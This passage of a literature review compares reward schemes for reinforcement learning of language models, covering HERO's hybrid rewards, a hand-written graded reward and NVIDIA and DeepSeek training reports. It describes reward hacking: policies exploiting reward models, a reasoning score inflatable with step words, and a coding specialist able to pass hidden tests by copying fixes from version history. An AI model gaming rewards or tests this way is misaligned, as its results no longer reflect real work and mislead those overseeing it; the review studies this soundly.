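HERO had the highest average in all six comparisons, beating the better of the other two rewards by 1.7 to 9.2 points. It also came first in all six with OctoThinker-8B, a weaker model, by 2.0 to 5.6 points.

HERO did best on the hard-to-check tests after training on checkable problems, where the rule is most reliable. Its lead was smaller when the training problems were hard to check. Tao and colleagues selected those problems by generating solutions and keeping the problems whose solutions failed the checker, so some may simply have been too difficult for the model that attempted them.

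The rows for the reward-model runs on hard-to-check and half-and-half problems have identical scores on all four checkable tests. This is very unlikely for separate runs, so at least one set of figures may be a copying error.

Training with a model that checks answers against the known solution comes closer to HERO's results than training with a rule. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the checker on the half-and-half problems, the trained policy scored 58.0 and 63.3, less than a point below HERO on each group of tests. HERO's lead was larger on checkable problems, at 3.9 and 3.8 points. Some of HERO's advantage over the rule may therefore come from crediting correct answers that the rule rejects, which a model verifier can also do.

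### Which parts of HERO helped

Further experiments used the checkable training problems. The last column gives accuracy on HardVerify-Math alone, so HERO's figure is higher than its average above.

| Reward | Checkable tests | HardVerify-Math |
|---|---|---|
| Rule alone | 58.3 | 61.0 |
| Weighted sum, best of three weights | 58.7 | 61.4 |
| Bands, ranking only the failing answers | 61.4 | 68.4 |
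| HERO without extra weight on uncertain prompts | 60.8 | 69.4 |
| HERO | 62.0 | 73.2 |
| HERO with a reward model ten times larger | 62.8 | 71.4 |

The weighted sum did not beat the rule by a meaningful margin, which may be partly due to differences in scale. If Tao and colleagues added raw scores with weights that sum to one, a nine-point lead from the reward model would cancel out the rule's reward for a correct answer, even when the rule had a weight of 0.9. The reward model's average score rose by far more than nine points in some of their runs.

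Most of HERO's gain came from ranking the failing answers. Ranking only the passing answers seems to have helped much less, with scores of 59.4 and 62.2. Ranking failing answers may help because it gives the policy something to learn from when every answer fails, or because it can favour correct answers that the checker wrongly rejected. The experiments don't separate these explanations.

The larger reward model made little difference. HardVerify-Math has only 250 problems, so its 1.8-point deficit there amounts to four or five problems.

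Tao and colleagues also tested the reward model as the only reward. In training on hard-to-check problems, the average score it gave rose from below 5 to over 30 in the first 100 steps. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100, and to almost zero by step 150. When half the training problems were checkable, accuracy reached about 80% at step 100 and then collapsed in the same way. When all of them were checkable, accuracy also reached about 80% and stayed there.

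These runs support DeepSeek's caution about neural reward models much more directly than its Codeforces figure does, because the reward and the measured accuracy both concern mathematics. The reward-model runs in the main table scored about 80% on MATH-500, so those scores must come from checkpoints before the collapse or from different runs. In long training, the gap between HERO and the reward model alone could be far larger than the table shows.

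### A hand-written partial score

Sahoo (2025), in *The Good, The Bad, and The Hybrid*, compared a strict reward, a graded one and mixtures of the two on GSM8K. The strict reward gave 1 point for the exact answer and a small bonus for the right format. The graded reward combined closeness to the correct number, fluency, signs of step-by-step reasoning, and agreement between the reasoning and the answer. The mixtures started with one reward and moved gradually to the other between steps 50 and 150 of a 200-step run.

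| Reward | Accuracy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 40% | 0.287 |
| Graded | 28% | 0.589 |
| Graded, then strict | 33% | 0.588 |
| Strict, then graded | 33% | 0.589 |

The graded reward gives nearly full credit for correctness to wrong answers that are numerically close. If the correct answer is 100, an answer of 98 earns at least 98% of that credit. The reasoning score counts length, mathematical symbols and words that mark steps, so a policy could raise it by adding "first" and "second" to poor reasoning. HERO's bands would keep the wrong answer's reward below the correct one's, but these mixtures don't guarantee that.

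The graded reward had the most stable training and reached its best accuracy as early as the mixtures did. These results don't support the abstract's claim that the mixtures made training faster and more stable than either reward alone.

The experiment used one random seed and 100 test problems, so a seven-point gap between the strict reward and the mixtures could easily be chance. An accuracy of 40% is also surprisingly low for Qwen3-4B. Tao and colleagues measured 67.5% for the base version of that model on MATH-500, a much harder test, so a formatting or set-up problem may have affected all four runs. The graded reward was also entirely hand-written, so the study can't show what happens when developers mix a rule with a learned reward model.

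### What developers did in 2026

*What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) calls reinforcement learning on verifiable or rubric-graded rewards a standard stage of post-training. It notes that most published recipes train on a mixture of datasets, so they can't show what any one dataset contributed. Individual rewards are hard to judge from developers' reports for the same reason, but the reports do show which combinations developers chose.

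Three reports cover models in the Nemotron family: *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), both from the chip company NVIDIA, and *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026), on a smaller model for local use. The table compares these models with R1 and its successor in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

| Model | Source of reward where code can't check | How the developer combined the rewards |
|---|---|---|
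| *DeepSeek-R1* | Helpfulness and safety models | One stage, with preferences in the last 400 steps |
| *Nemotron 3 Super* | Preference training | Checkable tasks, then software engineering, then preferences |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | Rubrics, with the policy as judge | Separate specialists, then distillation |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | Model that compares pairs of answers | One joint stage, then specialists and distillation |
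| *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* | Nemotron 3 Ultra's comparison model | Preferences, then agent tasks |

Developers haven't settled on when to do preference training. NVIDIA put it last for Nemotron 3 Super, while Nemotron 3.5 Bolt appears to have had it before training on agent tasks.

DeepSeek no longer uses reward models that output only a number. For tasks that are hard to verify, it writes rubrics and has the policy itself judge the answers. It trains this judging ability along with the policy's other skills. DeepSeek describes the resulting scores as highly robust and says the method needs few human annotations. But language models tend to favour their own answers, and Guo and colleagues found that a small model's general abilities declined when it served as its own judge.

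DeepSeek also replaced the stage that mixed rewards with on-policy distillation. It first trains more than ten specialists, each with rewards suited to its field. The final model then writes its own answers and learns to give each token the probability that the relevant specialist would give it. The training minimises

$$L = \sum_i w_i\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_i\big)$$

where $\pi$ is the final model, $\pi_i$ is specialist $i$ and $w_i$ is that specialist's weight. A correctness check and a rubric score no longer have to share a scale, because each affects only its own specialist. Unlike GRPO, distillation also gives separate feedback on every token. But if a specialist has learned to exploit its reward, the final model will probably learn the same trick from it.

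NVIDIA moved to distillation for a different reason. It first trained Nemotron 3 Ultra on all its tasks together, from mathematics to safety and chat. As the number of tasks grew, each had fewer examples in a training batch, which weakened the signal for each task and made the tasks harder to balance. NVIDIA therefore trained more than ten specialist models and distilled them into the main model in two rounds. The model met the constraints on 62.3% of IFBench prompts before reinforcement learning, 78.4% after the joint stage and 81.7% after distillation.

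NVIDIA trained the instruction-following specialist with code checks, language-model judges and preference data. It added the preference data to avoid "behavioral collapse" and overfitting, and to preserve response quality. This was a sensible precaution, given the drop in response quality that Yoon and colleagues measured in OLMo 3. But IFBench measures only whether responses meet constraints, so its scores can't show whether the precaution worked.

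NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* reports that larger and more capable policies exploited weaknesses in reward models more often, especially when the reward model was smaller or less capable than the policy. Gao and colleagues had found that policy size made little difference. The two findings are hard to compare because Gao and colleagues tested only two small policies and NVIDIA gives no measurements for its observation.

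Reward models that reason before judging reduced the problem, but substantial failures remained. NVIDIA then built a larger reward model from Nemotron 3 Ultra. It compares two answers and can take written principles into account, so developers can correct a weakness by changing the principles instead of retraining the model. After each round of preference training, NVIDIA looked for weaknesses in the policy and collected new data to address them.

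Rule-based rewards also needed protection from gaming. The software-engineering specialist was rewarded when its code passed hidden tests, but it could sometimes have passed them by copying the correct fix from the project's version history. To prevent this, NVIDIA deleted all later versions from the training environment and blocked commands that could download them again.
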